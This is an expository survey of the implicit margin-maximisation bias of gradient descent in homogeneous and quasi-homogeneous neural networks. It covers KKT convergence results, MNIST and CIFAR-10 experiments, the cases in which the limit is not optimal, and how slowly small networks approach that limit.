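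The quantity $\varphi$ might still be large at times, and training might come close to some limit direction only at those times. Lyu and Li ruled this out by showing that the direction turns by at most a constant times the increase in $\ln\rho$. So shortly after any late moment, there is another at which $\varphi$ is small and the direction has hardly changed. Every limit direction is therefore the limit of a sequence of increasingly accurate approximate KKT points. By a known theorem in optimisation, such a limit is a KKT point if some direction raises all the tight margins at once. By Euler's identity, $\theta$ itself is such a direction.

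The same reasoning gives a weak guarantee for finite times. Bringing the error in the first condition below $\varepsilon$ may require $\ln\rho$ to grow by an amount of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Since $\rho$ grows only like $(\ln t)^{1/L}$, the resulting bound on training time is doubly exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

For steps of finite size, the equation for the loss holds only up to an error that depends on the curvature of the loss. In smooth networks the curvature shrinks along with the loss, so the error can be bounded. At the kink of a ReLU the curvature is unbounded, so the argument for gradient descent fails for ReLU networks.

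### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lyu and Li trained two convolutional networks, each with four trainable layers, on MNIST images of handwritten digits, using stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of 100. One network had biases in every layer, and the other had them only in the first, which preserves homogeneity. Neither version of the theorem strictly covers these runs, because both networks used ReLUs and were trained with finite, noisy steps. Lyu and Li normalised the margin by the product of the layers' norms instead of a power of the total norm. A smoothed version of this margin also never decreases under gradient flow once the loss is small enough.

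With a constant learning rate of 0.01, both networks fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. Their normalised margins kept rising, but slowly, because the steps shrink along with the loss, and reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

To speed this up, Lyu and Li tied the learning rate to the loss, setting it to $\alpha$ divided by the average training loss of the previous epoch, with $\alpha = 0.1$ at first. If the loss fell during an epoch, they multiplied $\alpha$ by about 1.15; otherwise, they divided $\alpha$ by about 1.07 and ran the epoch again. The loss then fell below $10^{-800}$, which is too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to store, so the program had to track its logarithm. After 10,000 epochs the margin had reached about 0.0012, more than six times the margin with the constant rate.

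For the network without later biases, they recorded the following:

| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.0000565 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.0000950 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.000130 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.000461 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The margin grew 21-fold, but test accuracy did not improve. Accuracy was above 99%, which left little room for improvement, so MNIST alone would be a poor test. But Lyu and Li also trained VGGNet-16, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with and without biases. The normalised margin again rose under both learning rates, and test accuracy changed only slightly during 10,000 epochs with the loss-based rate. They left this mismatch with margin-based theories of generalisation as an open question, but mentioned that a different definition of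 margin might track test accuracy better.

These runs support the claim that training increases the margin, even when the theorem's conditions are not quite met. They count against the idea that increasing the margin late in training improves predictions. They do not settle whether the margin a network has when it first fits the data affects its predictions, because all five networks in the table were well past that point.

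The margin did affect robustness, meaning the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network misclassifies. If moving an image by a distance $d$ changes the output of the normalised network by at most $\beta d$, then the distance to the nearest misclassified image is at least the image's normalised margin divided by $\beta$. Lyu and Li estimated these distances for the five MNIST networks with a standard method that searches for small changes that cause misclassification. On training images, for changes of length below about 0.3 (with pixel values between 0 and 1), robustness increased with training time across all five networks. For larger changes, the last network was no longer clearly more robust than the middle three, but it was always more robust than the first. On test images, the five were nearly indistinguishable for changes below about 0.2. For larger changes, longer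 training again improved robustness, at least over the first four networks.

Robustness grew more slowly than the margin. Lyu and Li suspected that $\beta$ also changes during training, in which case a larger margin need not mean a proportionally larger distance.

### Whether the direction settles

The theorem restricts where limit directions can lie, but it leaves open whether there is only one. The weights might keep circling among several, and the central inequality does not rule this out. The direction covers a distance of $\tan\varphi$ per unit of $\ln\rho$, so its path is finite only if the integral of $\tan\varphi$ is finite. The inequality bounds only the integral of $\tan^2\varphi$. If $\tan\varphi$ fell like $1/\ln\rho$, the integral of $\tan^2\varphi$ would be finite but the path would be infinitely long. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function, shaped like a Mexican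 hat with a spiral groove, on which gradient flow circles forever.

Ji and Telgarsky proved that this cannot happen in ordinary networks. They assumed the network is *definable*, a condition from mathematical logic that holds for functions built in finitely many steps from pieces such as polynomials, exponentials and maxima. Such functions cannot oscillate infinitely often as the spiral groove does. For these networks there is an increasing function $\Psi$, with $\Psi(0) = 0$, such that late in training the distance the direction has still to travel is at most a constant times $\Psi(\tilde\gamma_\infty - \tilde\gamma)$. The remaining growth of the margin therefore limits how much further the direction can turn, so its path has finite length and the direction converges. The normalised outputs also converge, as do the predictions wherever the limiting output is not zero.

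If the gradients of the network are also locally Lipschitz, which excludes the plain ReLU but includes its square, then $\varphi$ itself tends to zero, and not merely at selected moments. In two cases Ji and Telgarsky could then say more about the limit than that it is a KKT point:

- In a deep linear network (several layers of weights with no activation functions between them), the product of the layers converges to the SVM direction, and each layer approaches a matrix of rank one.
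- In a two-layer network with squared ReLUs, the final margin is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best that even an infinitely wide network could reach, if at some time the neurons are within $\varepsilon$ of their final directions and still cover all possible directions to within $\varepsilon$. In high dimensions such a covering takes an enormous number of neurons.

They also tracked the normalised margin of every CIFAR-10 training image during stochastic gradient descent. The margins levelled off in a bias-free version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, which meets the conditions on the architecture. The margins also levelled off in an unmodified DenseNet, which the theory does not cover because it has biases and skip connections.

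### Finite, noisy steps on ReLU networks

In practice, ReLU networks are trained on random batches with steps of finite size. *The late-stage training dynamics of (stochastic) subgradient descent on homogeneous neural networks* (Schechtman and Schreuder, 2025) extends the KKT result to this case for the exponential and logistic losses with a constant step size.

Their proof tracks the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ instead of the weights. Each training step moves the direction slightly uphill on the margin and adds random noise that averages to zero. The effective size of this step is roughly the loss times $\|\theta\|^{L-2}$, so it shrinks during training even though the step size for the weights is fixed, but slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity. Under these conditions, a standard theory of noisy algorithms shows that the noise averages out and the direction approaches the same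 set of points as the noiseless flow would. If the slope used at each kink is one that Lyu and Li also allow, this set consists of the KKT points of the max-margin problem. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients in practice, can return other values at kinks, and the set may then be somewhat larger.

Schechtman and Schreuder make a stronger assumption than Lyu and Li, who need the loss to be below the threshold only once and then prove that the network continues to fit the data. Schechtman and Schreuder assume that the normalised margin eventually stays above some positive number. Without this assumption, a large or unlucky step could undo the fit, and they know of no general way to rule that out. With it, the step size can be as large as one likes. Their result does not show that the direction converges to a single point of the set.

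### Biases, skip connections and normalisation layers

Most networks in use are not homogeneous. *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues, 2022) handles many of them by letting parameters scale at different rates. A network is *quasi-homogeneous* if each parameter $\theta_i$ has a rate $\lambda_i \ge 0$ such that multiplying every $\theta_i$ by $c^{\lambda_i}$ multiplies the output by $c$. In a two-layer ReLU network with biases, the output bias can have rate 1 and every other parameter rate 1/2. Multiplying the output bias by four and the other parameters by two then multiplies the output by four.

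Under gradient flow, such a network also approaches a KKT point of a max-margin problem, but the norm in that problem includes only the parameters with the highest rate. In ResNet-18, whose normalisation layers make the scale of earlier weights irrelevant, these are the weights and biases of the last layer. In a plain network with biases, the only such parameter is the output bias. Beyond the assumptions of Lyu and Li, the proof requires that the suitably normalised parameters converge and that the network cannot separate the data without its highest-rate parameters.

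Maximising a margin can make the classifier worse if the norm that defines it ignores most of the parameters. Kunin and colleagues considered a linear classifier that separates two balls of radius $r$, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with $\|\mu\| = 1$. If each coordinate has a single parameter as its weight, training finds the boundary halfway between the balls, at a distance of $1 - r$ from each. If some coordinates instead have a weight that is a product of several parameters, the single-parameter weights have the highest rate, and training keeps only those small. If the part of $\mu$ in the coordinates with product weights has length 0.5, then by their formula balls of radius 0.51 are only 0.15 from the boundary, compared with 0.49 when every weight is a single parameter. As the radius shrinks towards 0.5, the distance goes to zero, although smaller balls ought to be easier to separate.

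Below a radius of 0.5, the highest-rate weights are no longer necessary. In simulations, these weights vanished, and training then minimised the norm of the next group. Kunin and colleagues conjectured that this happens in general.

They also used their theorem to explain *neural collapse*, a pattern that often appears late in training. In the last hidden layer, all training images of a class have the same activations, and the classes are equally far apart. If the last hidden layer is normalised and the network is flexible enough to give every training image any activations, each global optimum of the max-margin problem has this form. This result doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it would also hold for random labels. Collapse by itself is therefore not evidence that a network will generalise.

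Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, kept the ordinary scaling and allowed an error in Euler's identity. A network $f$ is *near-homogeneous* of order $M$ if

$$\big|\langle \nabla_\theta f, \theta\rangle - M f\big| \;\le\; p'(\|\theta\|)$$

for some polynomial $p$ of degree at most $M$ with non-negative coefficients, and if similar polynomials limit the size of $f$ and its gradient. The error can then grow at most like $\|\theta\|^{M-1}$, one power more slowly than the output. Take a two-layer network with an output bias $b$. The main part contributes twice its own value to the inner product and the bias contributes $b$, so the error is $|b|$, which is at most $\|\theta\|$. The network is near-homogeneous of order 2.

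The loss threshold becomes stricter as well. At some time the average loss over the $n$ examples has to be below

$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{-p_a(\|\theta\|)},$$

where $p_a$ is a polynomial of degree at most $M - 1$ that Cai and colleagues compute from $p$. They call this *strong separability*. For a homogeneous network $p_a$ is zero and the condition is the old one. In the example with the output bias, $p_a(\|\theta\|) = \|\theta\|$, so with 1,000 training examples and weights of length 20 the average loss must be below about $2 \times 10^{-12}$.

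Under these two conditions a modified margin increases, the direction converges, and the rates of Lyu and Li still hold. If the network is also continuously differentiable in its weights and its gradient is nearly homogeneous too, the limit is a KKT point. The max-margin problem is then that of the *homogenisation* of the network, the part of the output that dominates when the weights are very large:

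$$f_H(\theta; x) = \lim_{r \to \infty} \frac{f(r\theta; x)}{r^M}.$$

An output bias drops out of $f_H$, so the two extensions cover opposite cases for networks with such a bias. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues applies when the network needs the bias to separate the data, and the theorem of Cai and colleagues applies when the rest of the network already separates the data without it. In the second case, the bias becomes irrelevant in the limit and the norm of the other parameters matters, much as the conjecture predicts.

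Skip connections that bypass layers with weights drop out of $f_H$ too, since the path through every layer has the highest order. Strong separability implies that $f_H$ classifies all the training data correctly. For a ResNet, this means the network would have to fit the data with its skip connections removed, and after ordinary training it probably would not. The theorem covers ResNets without batch normalisation, but it describes a stage of training that they may reach very late or never. Cai and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist whenever the homogenisation can separate the data. Their proof that training reaches such weights covers only one small network, with two layers and a residual connection, trained from zero on symmetric, linearly separable data.

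Their results extend to gradient descent with any constant step size $\eta$, but only if the network is twice differentiable and the loss is below a bound proportional to $1/\eta$. Normalisation layers and the softmax function do not fit the definition of homogeneity, because their outputs stay bounded however large their inputs become. The results therefore do not cover ResNets with batch normalisation or transformers with standard softmax attention.

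## When the limit does not maximise the margin

The KKT point in Lyu and Li's theorem need not be an optimum, and a small change to the weights may even increase the normalised margin. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) suggests that the KKT conditions may be the best description of optimality one can hope for in non-convex problems of this kind. Stronger guarantees exist, but they need specific assumptions about the network, the data or the starting weights.

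### A second KKT point in the two-parameter model

The model $f(x) = u_1^2 x_1 + u_2^2 x_2$ with the single example $(2, 1)$ is small enough to list all its KKT points. The margin is $q = 2u_1^2 + u_2^2$ and its gradient is $(4u_1, 2u_2)$, so the first KKT condition is

$$u_1 = 4\lambda u_1, \qquad u_2 = 2\lambda u_2.$$

If both weights were non-zero, $\lambda$ would have to equal both 1/4 and 1/2. One weight must therefore be zero, which leaves two points, up to signs:

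- $(1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$, with $\lambda = 1/4$, squared length 1/2 and normalised margin 2.
- $(0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 1/2$, squared length 1 and normalised margin 1.

The point $(0, 1)$ is not even a local optimum. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, the nearby point $(\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}, \sqrt{1-\varepsilon})$ also has margin 1, but its squared length is $1 - \varepsilon/2$. The point $(0, 1)$ still satisfies the KKT conditions because the margin depends on the square of $u_1$. The margin's derivative with respect to $u_1$ is therefore zero at $u_1 = 0$, however useful the first feature is, and the stationarity condition for $u_1$ reduces to $0 = 0$.

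If both weights start positive, gradient flow keeps the ratio $u_1/u_2^2$ at its starting value $c$, so $u_1/u_2 = c\,u_2$ grows without limit. If $u_1$ starts at zero, it stays there, and the flow ends at $(0, 1)$.

A random start would almost never have $u_1 = 0$, but a start with $u_1$ close to zero can still greatly delay margin maximisation. From $(0.01, 1)$, the first weight catches up with the second only when both equal 100 and the loss is $e^{-30{,}000}$. When the loss reaches $10^{-308}$, about the smallest number that ordinary floating-point arithmetic stores at full precision, the normalised margin is still only 1.06.

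### Guarantees for different architectures

Vardi and colleagues studied when the KKT point that gradient flow reaches is an optimum. Their networks have no biases, but may lack some connections or use the same weight in several places, as convolutional networks do. The table gives the strongest guarantee for each kind of network. "None" means the limit may not even be a local optimum.

| Network | Linear | ReLU |
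|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | global optimum | none |
| Two layers, some connections missing | none | none |
| The same, if no neuron's incoming weights are all zero in the limit | global optimum | none |
| The same, if every neuron also has a non-zero input on every training example | global optimum | local optimum |
| Two layers with shared weights, even with non-zero inputs | none | none |
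| Three or more layers with connections missing, even with non-zero inputs | none | none |

For fully connected linear networks, the guarantee holds at any depth. The proof uses Ji and Telgarsky's result that the product of the layers converges to the SVM direction. In the limit, the rank-one layers are aligned, so the norm of their product equals the product of their norms. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant, so this difference becomes negligible as the norms grow, and in the limit all $m$ layers have the same norm $C$. Any other network with the same margin needs layer norms whose product is at least $C^m$. By the AM-GM inequality, the squares of those norms sum to at least $mC^2$, which is the squared norm of the limit.

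Missing connections can break this guarantee. In a diagonal network, each hidden neuron receives only one input feature. With two layers, the network computes $u_1 v_1 x_1 + u_2 v_2 x_2$, which is the two-parameter model with each square replaced by a product of two separate weights. If both weights on the better feature start at zero, they stay at zero under gradient flow, so the network never uses that feature.

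### A ReLU neuron that never becomes active

Vardi and colleagues gave an example of failure for ReLU networks that does not require any weights to start at exactly zero. The network has two hidden neurons, and the training inputs are $x_1 = (1, \tfrac14)$ and $x_2 = (-1, \tfrac14)$, both labelled $+1$. Suppose neuron 1 starts active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and neuron 2 starts inactive on both.

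Neuron 2 then has zero gradient and never changes, while neuron 1 has to fit both examples. The inputs pull its first incoming weight in opposite directions, so that weight stays bounded while the second incoming weight grows. After rescaling to margin 1, the limit is

$$w_1 = (0, 2), \quad v_1 = 2, \quad w_2 = (0, 0), \quad v_2 = 0,$$

with squared norm 8. Neuron 2 has not shrunk, but its fixed weights are negligible next to those of neuron 1.

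Using neuron 2 would shorten the weight vector. For small $\varepsilon$, take

$$w_1 = (\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2},\, 2 - 2\varepsilon), \quad v_1 = 2, \quad w_2 = (-\sqrt{2\varepsilon},\, 0), \quad v_2 = \sqrt{2\varepsilon}.$$

Neuron 1 now points more towards $x_1$. It still outputs 1 on $x_1$ but only $1 - 2\varepsilon$ on $x_2$, and neuron 2 supplies the missing $2\varepsilon$. Shortening neuron 1 reduces the squared norm by about $8\varepsilon$, while neuron 2 adds only $4\varepsilon$, so the limit is not a local optimum.

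With one neuron for each example, a squared norm of about 3.9 is enough, so gradient flow ends with less than half the best normalised margin. The gap grows without limit for inputs $(\pm 1, h)$ as $h$ approaches 0, because fitting both examples with one neuron takes a squared norm of $2/h$, while using two neurons takes only about 4. At $h = 0.01$, the best margin is about 50 times the one that gradient flow reaches.

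This happens with positive probability under standard random initialisation, even if the inputs change slightly. If the incoming weights start in uniformly random directions, a neuron has a 7.8% chance of being active on both inputs and the same chance of being inactive on both. The probability of meeting all the conditions in this example is therefore low, about 0.6%, after accounting for the sign of the outgoing weight and the fact that either neuron can be the inactive one. A wide network would almost certainly start with some neurons active on only one example, so the construction does not show that wide networks often fail in this way.

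### Why zero weights and zero inputs matter

In the diagonal network and the two-neuron ReLU network, some neuron has zero weights in the limit. Vardi and colleagues note that gradient descent often produces networks without such neurons. For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, having no such neurons in the limit guarantees a global optimum.

To see why, we can combine the weights of each neuron into one vector, $z_j = v_j w_j$. Gradient flow keeps $\|w_j\|^2 - v_j^2$ constant, so in the limit $\|w_j\| = |v_j|$ and half the squared norm of the network equals $\sum_j \|z_j\|$. The output of a linear network is linear in the $z_j$, so minimising this sum under the margin constraints is a convex problem. If every $z_j$ is non-zero, the KKT conditions of the original problem imply those of the convex one, and the limit is a global optimum. At $z_j = 0$, the convex problem's conditions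 also limit how much an unused neuron could add to the margins per unit of length, while the original problem's conditions again reduce to $0 = 0$.

For a ReLU network, the argument works only as long as each neuron stays active on the same training examples. If no neuron has an input of exactly zero on any training example, small changes to the weights don't change which examples activate each neuron, and the limit is at least a local optimum.

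The argument fails when a neuron's pre-activation is zero, which is the kink of the ReLU. Consider the four inputs $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(-1,0)$, all with label $+1$, and four neurons, each with one of these inputs as its incoming weights and an outgoing weight of 1. Each neuron is active on its own input and has a pre-activation of zero on the two neighbouring inputs. This is a KKT point, and gradient flow reaches it from a suitable initialisation. But if each neuron's incoming weights turn slightly clockwise, the neuron can output $1 - \varepsilon$ on its own input and $\varepsilon$ on the next. All the margins remain 1, while the squared norm of the weights falls from 8 to about $8 - 8\varepsilon$.

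Even a local optimum can be far from the best solution. This happens when the input $(0, -1)$, also with label $+1$, is added to the example with $(\pm 1, \tfrac14)$. From one starting point, gradient flow uses one neuron for the original pair and the other for the new input, and the squared norm at margin 1 is 10. Dividing the examples differently between the neurons reduces this to about 5.1. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under the logistic loss, gradient flow converges to a direction with the same normalised margin as a local optimum if the weights are large enough and their direction is close enough to that of the optimum. In the three-example case, a region of starting points therefore leads to the worse solution.

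With shared weights, symmetry can keep gradient descent from finding a solution with a larger margin. Vardi and colleagues applied one filter to two patches of an input, $(4, 0.71)$ and $(-4, 0.71)$. If the filter starts as $(0, 1)$ and the two outgoing weights are equal, the contributions of 4 and $-4$ to the gradient always cancel. The filter's first weight therefore stays at zero, although tilting the filter and making the outgoing weights unequal would increase the margin.

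In diagonal networks with three or more layers, putting unequal weights on two equally useful features can give a smaller norm than putting equal weights on them. If gradient flow starts with equal weights, they stay equal, so it again fails to reach the smaller-norm solution. Apart from the two-neuron ReLU example, most of these failures depend on a special starting point, and Vardi and colleagues did not work out how likely they are from a random start.

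They also proved a weaker guarantee for linear networks of any depth, including those with missing or shared weights. In the limit, each layer has the smallest norm possible given the other layers, so any improvement has to change at least two layers at once.

### Infinitely wide networks

If a network has neurons in every direction, the max-margin problem becomes convex. Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, used this to prove that gradient flow can reach a global optimum. Let $\omega$ stand for the incoming and outgoing weights of one neuron, scaled to length 1, and let $\phi(\omega; x)$ be its contribution to the output. An infinitely wide network computes

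$$f(x) = \int \phi(\omega; x)\, d\nu(\omega),$$

where the measure $\nu$ gives the amount of weight in each direction $\omega$. The *variation norm* of $f$ is the smallest total amount of weight that can represent it. In a finite network, this amount corresponds to the squared norm of the parameters. The output is linear in $\nu$, so finding the largest margin among functions with variation norm at most 1 is a convex problem.

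The result has the following requirements:

- **Width.** The number of neurons must go to infinity. Finite networks approach the best margin as width and training time both grow, but there is no bound on how much of either they need.
- **Data.** The network must be able to fit any labels on the training inputs. For ReLU and squared-ReLU networks, it is enough that the inputs are distinct.
- **Initialisation.** The starting weights must cover every direction, as Gaussian weights do.
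- **Activation.** The full theorem covers smooth activations such as the squared ReLU. For the plain ReLU, Chizat and Bach needed a further assumption that they consider probably too strong, and they replaced the training set with a continuous distribution of inputs.

They also assumed that the distribution of weight over directions and the relative influence of the training examples both converge, which nobody had proved in their setting.

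The two-parameter model illustrates why coverage matters. The weight on the better feature grows faster in relative terms and eventually dominates, unless it starts at zero. In a wide network, neurons in a better direction can likewise outgrow the others if some are present at initialisation. If all the neurons start at the same point, they stay together, and the limit is usually not optimal. Ji and Telgarsky's covering condition serves a similar purpose for finite networks, but it requires a width exponential in the input dimension.

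The theorem allows any labels, so Chizat and Bach needed a further assumption about the data to bound the test error. Suppose that some projection onto $r$ of the $d$ input dimensions keeps the classes at least $\Delta$ apart, and that inputs have length at most $R$. For small enough $\Delta$, the main term of their bound on test error is then of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{R}{\Delta}\right)^{(r+3)/(2-\varepsilon)}$$

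for $n$ training examples and any small $\varepsilon > 0$. If gradient descent trains only the output layer, it maximises the margin for a kernel norm instead, and the exponent contains $d$ in place of $r$. With $r = 2$ and $d = 15$, the exponents are about 2.5 and 9.

An experiment compared training both layers of a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons with training only the output layer. The inputs formed a three-by-three grid of clusters in two dimensions, each cluster had a random class, and any further dimensions were noise. Training both layers gave lower test errors in high dimensions. This agrees with the bounds, but they do not predict the size of the errors. For 256 examples in 15 dimensions, the main term of the bound for the fully trained network is about 60 times an unspecified constant, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

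The scale of the starting weights affected the path training took to the limit. When these weights had a standard deviation of 40 and the early steps were small, the network first approached the max-margin classifier of its *tangent kernel*, a linear approximation to the network around its starting weights. It only later moved towards the solution with the largest margin in the variation norm.

### Small starting weights and symmetric data

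Lyu and colleagues showed that training can reach the global optimum without a very wide network, but they made much stronger assumptions about the data. They studied two-layer networks with *leaky ReLUs*, which multiply negative inputs by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The training set must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input $x$ it also contains $-x$ with the opposite label.

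On such data, every network with the largest normalised margin computes a linear function. Replacing each neuron with a pair of neurons that have opposite weights makes the output linear without reducing the normalised margin. The linear function with the largest margin is the SVM solution.

Lyu and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches this solution if the random starting weights are small enough. With $m \ge 2$ neurons, the probability of success is at least $1 - 2^{-(m-1)}$, which is one half for two neurons and 99.8% for ten. The proof also needs some technical conditions, for instance to rule out starting points from which gradient flow can continue in more than one way. It follows training through three phases:

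1. While the weights are tiny, the outputs are close to zero and every example has the same influence. Each neuron turns towards the average of the label-times-input vectors if its outgoing weight becomes positive, or towards the opposite direction if it becomes negative.
2. Each of these groups then behaves like a single neuron, so the whole network follows nearly the same path as one with two neurons. The proof fails if all $m$ neurons join the same group, which accounts for the $2^{-(m-1)}$.
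3. The two-neuron network converges to the SVM solution. Because optima attract gradient flow, the full network converges to it too.

Satisfying the KKT conditions does not guarantee the maximum margin. For example, suppose the inputs $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ have label $+1$ and their negatives have label $-1$. A ReLU network then has a KKT point with a bent decision boundary and a normalised margin of 0.207, below the maximum of 0.25. Lyu and colleagues constructed similar points for leaky ReLUs. Gradient flow does not reach them when the starting weights are small.

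All KKT points of a two-layer ReLU network compute the same function and have the largest margin if any two inputs with the same label have a positive inner product and any two with different labels have an inner product of zero or less. In this case, maximising the margin splits into a separate convex problem for each class.

### Three extra examples that make the margin suboptimal

The result for symmetric data is fragile. Lyu and colleagues started from any linearly separable dataset, with SVM direction $w^*$ of length 1, and added three examples with label $+1$:

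$$H w^*, \qquad \varepsilon w^* + K w_\perp, \qquad \varepsilon w^* - K w_\perp.$$

Here $w_\perp$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $w^*$, $H$ and $K$ are large, and $\varepsilon$ is small. The last two examples are close to the SVM boundary but far from each other, like the inputs $(\pm 1, \tfrac14)$ in the ReLU construction. A network can get a larger margin on them with separate neurons whose weight vectors tilt in opposite directions.

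Gradient flow from small starting weights does not find this solution. The example $H w^*$ dominates the early phase and makes neurons with positive outgoing weights grow much faster than those with negative ones. The positive neurons turn in nearly the same direction and act as one leaky ReLU, whose decision boundary is linear. The network converges to $\tfrac12 \max(w^* \cdot x,\, \alpha\, w^* \cdot x)$, which has a suboptimal margin. This holds for any width $m$, with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, if each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start with equal norms, the starting weights are small enough, and a technical condition on the uniqueness of the flow holds.

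The network can still predict well despite its smaller margin. It has the SVM boundary of the original data, so if the true rule is linear with direction $w^*$, it classifies every new example correctly, while a bent boundary with a larger margin would make mistakes. In another example from the same work, the negative examples lie to the left of a vertical line and the positive examples lie to the right, in one row higher than the negatives and one row lower. Gradient descent from small weights again gave a linear boundary, which passes very close to the nearest positive examples. A bent boundary could stay much further from them, which would help if the true boundary were bent or if inputs might shift slightly.

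*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) derives results on test error for certain high-dimensional data from the KKT conditions alone, so a proof of generalisation does not always need the largest margin.

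## How close training comes to the limit

Lyu and Li's theorem describes a limit that no real training run reaches, and their guarantee for finite training times is too weak to show how close a run gets. Researchers have instead calculated the distance to the limit in networks small enough to solve, and have checked the weights of trained image classifiers for signs of the KKT conditions. In the small networks, the last part of the approach to the limit can take longer than any real training run could last. Yet some image classifiers seem to satisfy one of the conditions closely enough that their training images can be recovered from the weights.

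### Two neurons and two examples

Smorodinsky and colleagues study the four-parameter network $\max(0, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0, w_2 x + b_2)$, which has to give $x = 1$ a positive output and $x = -1$ a negative one. It does both once the average exponential loss is below one half. Neuron 1 must then be active at $x = 1$ and neuron 2 at $x = -1$. Either neuron may also be active on the other example, where it pushes the output the wrong way, but gradient descent lowers the neuron's input there until it switches off. After finitely many steps, each neuron is active on only one example, which Smorodinsky and colleagues call specialisation.

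From then on, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ follows simple rules:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + \tfrac{\eta}{2} e^{-(w_1 + b_1)}, \qquad b_1 \leftarrow b_1 + \tfrac{\eta}{2} e^{-(w_1 + b_1)},$$

$$w_2 \leftarrow w_2 - \tfrac{\eta}{2} e^{-(b_2 - w_2)}, \qquad b_2 \leftarrow b_2 + \tfrac{\eta}{2} e^{-(b_2 - w_2)}.$$

The exponents contain the two margins, $m_1 = w_1 + b_1$ at $x = 1$ and $m_2 = b_2 - w_2$ at $x = -1$. The prediction changes sign where the two neurons cancel, at the threshold

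$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

At first there may be a gap between the examples in which neither neuron is active and the output is zero, but it closes after finitely many steps. The best threshold is 0.

The proof that $x^*$ approaches 0 only like $1/\ln t$ rests on what the rules leave unchanged. The weight and bias of neuron 1 always grow by the same amount, so $w_1 - b_1$ keeps its value forever, and so does $w_2 + b_2$. The margin $m_1$ grows by $\eta e^{-m_1}$ per step, which means that $e^{m_1}$ grows by about $\eta$ per step and $m_1$ itself like $\ln(\eta t)$. The same holds for $m_2$, and the difference between the two margins vanishes. Writing the threshold in terms of these quantities gives

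$$x^* = \frac{(w_1 - b_1) + (w_2 + b_2) + (m_2 - m_1)}{(w_1 - b_1) - (w_2 + b_2) + (m_1 + m_2)}.$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting point, and the denominator grows like $2\ln(\eta t)$. The constant is zero only for exceptional starting points.

Slow growth of the weights does not by itself establish this conclusion, since the biases could in principle have moved the threshold to 0 quickly while the weights were still small. They don't, because the imbalance between the network's two neurons persists throughout training.

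Suppose both biases start at zero, with $w_1 = 2.5$ and $w_2 = -0.5$. The numerator $b_2 - b_1$ then tends to 1. The largest possible normalised margin is also 1, and one unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ steps of gradient descent. Under gradient flow $m_1 = \ln(e^{2.5} + t)$ and $m_2 = \ln(e^{0.5} + t)$, which gives the following values.

| Time | Threshold $x^*$ | Normalised margin | Angle from the limit direction | Training loss |
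|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 54° | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.74 | 33° | 0.065 |
| 100 | 0.154 | 0.92 | 21° | 0.0094 |
| $10^6$ | 0.065 | 0.992 | 7.4° | $10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.034 | 0.998 | 3.7° | $10^{-12}$ |
| $10^{43}$ | 0.010 | 0.9998 | 1.0° | $10^{-43}$ |

The threshold starts at its best position, 0, because the biases are zero and both neurons have their kink there. Training moves it to about 0.17 by time 25, then brings it back extremely slowly. Meanwhile, the normalised margin rises almost to its maximum. The gap between the margin and its maximum shrinks like $1/(\ln t)^2$, faster than the error in the threshold, so a network can have 99% of the best normalised margin and still have a visibly misplaced threshold.

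### How slow is too slow?

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 from 10,000 random starting points, each with zero biases and normally distributed weights of variance 2 (He initialisation). The 2,368 runs that reached a small loss were those in which $w_1$ started positive and $w_2$ negative, about one in four. The numerator of the threshold settled in all of these runs, mostly within a few hundred thousand steps.

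It settles at a size equal to half the difference between the starting values of $|w_1|$ and $|w_2|$. By their formula for its distribution, which the runs matched closely, this size is 1 or more in just over 10% of successful runs. In those runs, the threshold is roughly $1/\ln(\eta t)$ or larger. With a numerator of 1, the threshold is about 0.07 after $10^6$ units of time, or 20 million steps at their step size, and takes about $e^{100}$ units (more than $10^{43}$) to fall to 0.01. The median numerator is about 0.38, so a typical successful run has a threshold near 0.03 after $10^6$ units and needs around $10^{16}$ units to reach 0.01.

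They also proved an explicit bound for one range of starting points. If the biases are zero, $w_1$ starts between 2.7 and 3, $w_2$ starts between $-0.5$ and 0, and the step size is at most 0.3, then

$$x^* \ge \frac{1}{25 + 5\ln(1 + 4\eta t)} \quad \text{for all } t \ge 7/\eta.$$

This shows that the slow rate matters even at times that are not astronomically long. But He initialisation falls in that range only about 0.15% of the time, and after $10^6$ units of time the bound guarantees an error of only 0.01. The simulations are therefore more informative.

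Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow, which is fair if one needs the boundary within 1% of its best position, for instance to certify how far an input can shift before its label changes. Slow convergence matters much less for ordinary prediction. If the true boundary is at 0 and new inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, a threshold of 0.07 misclassifies 3.5% of them.

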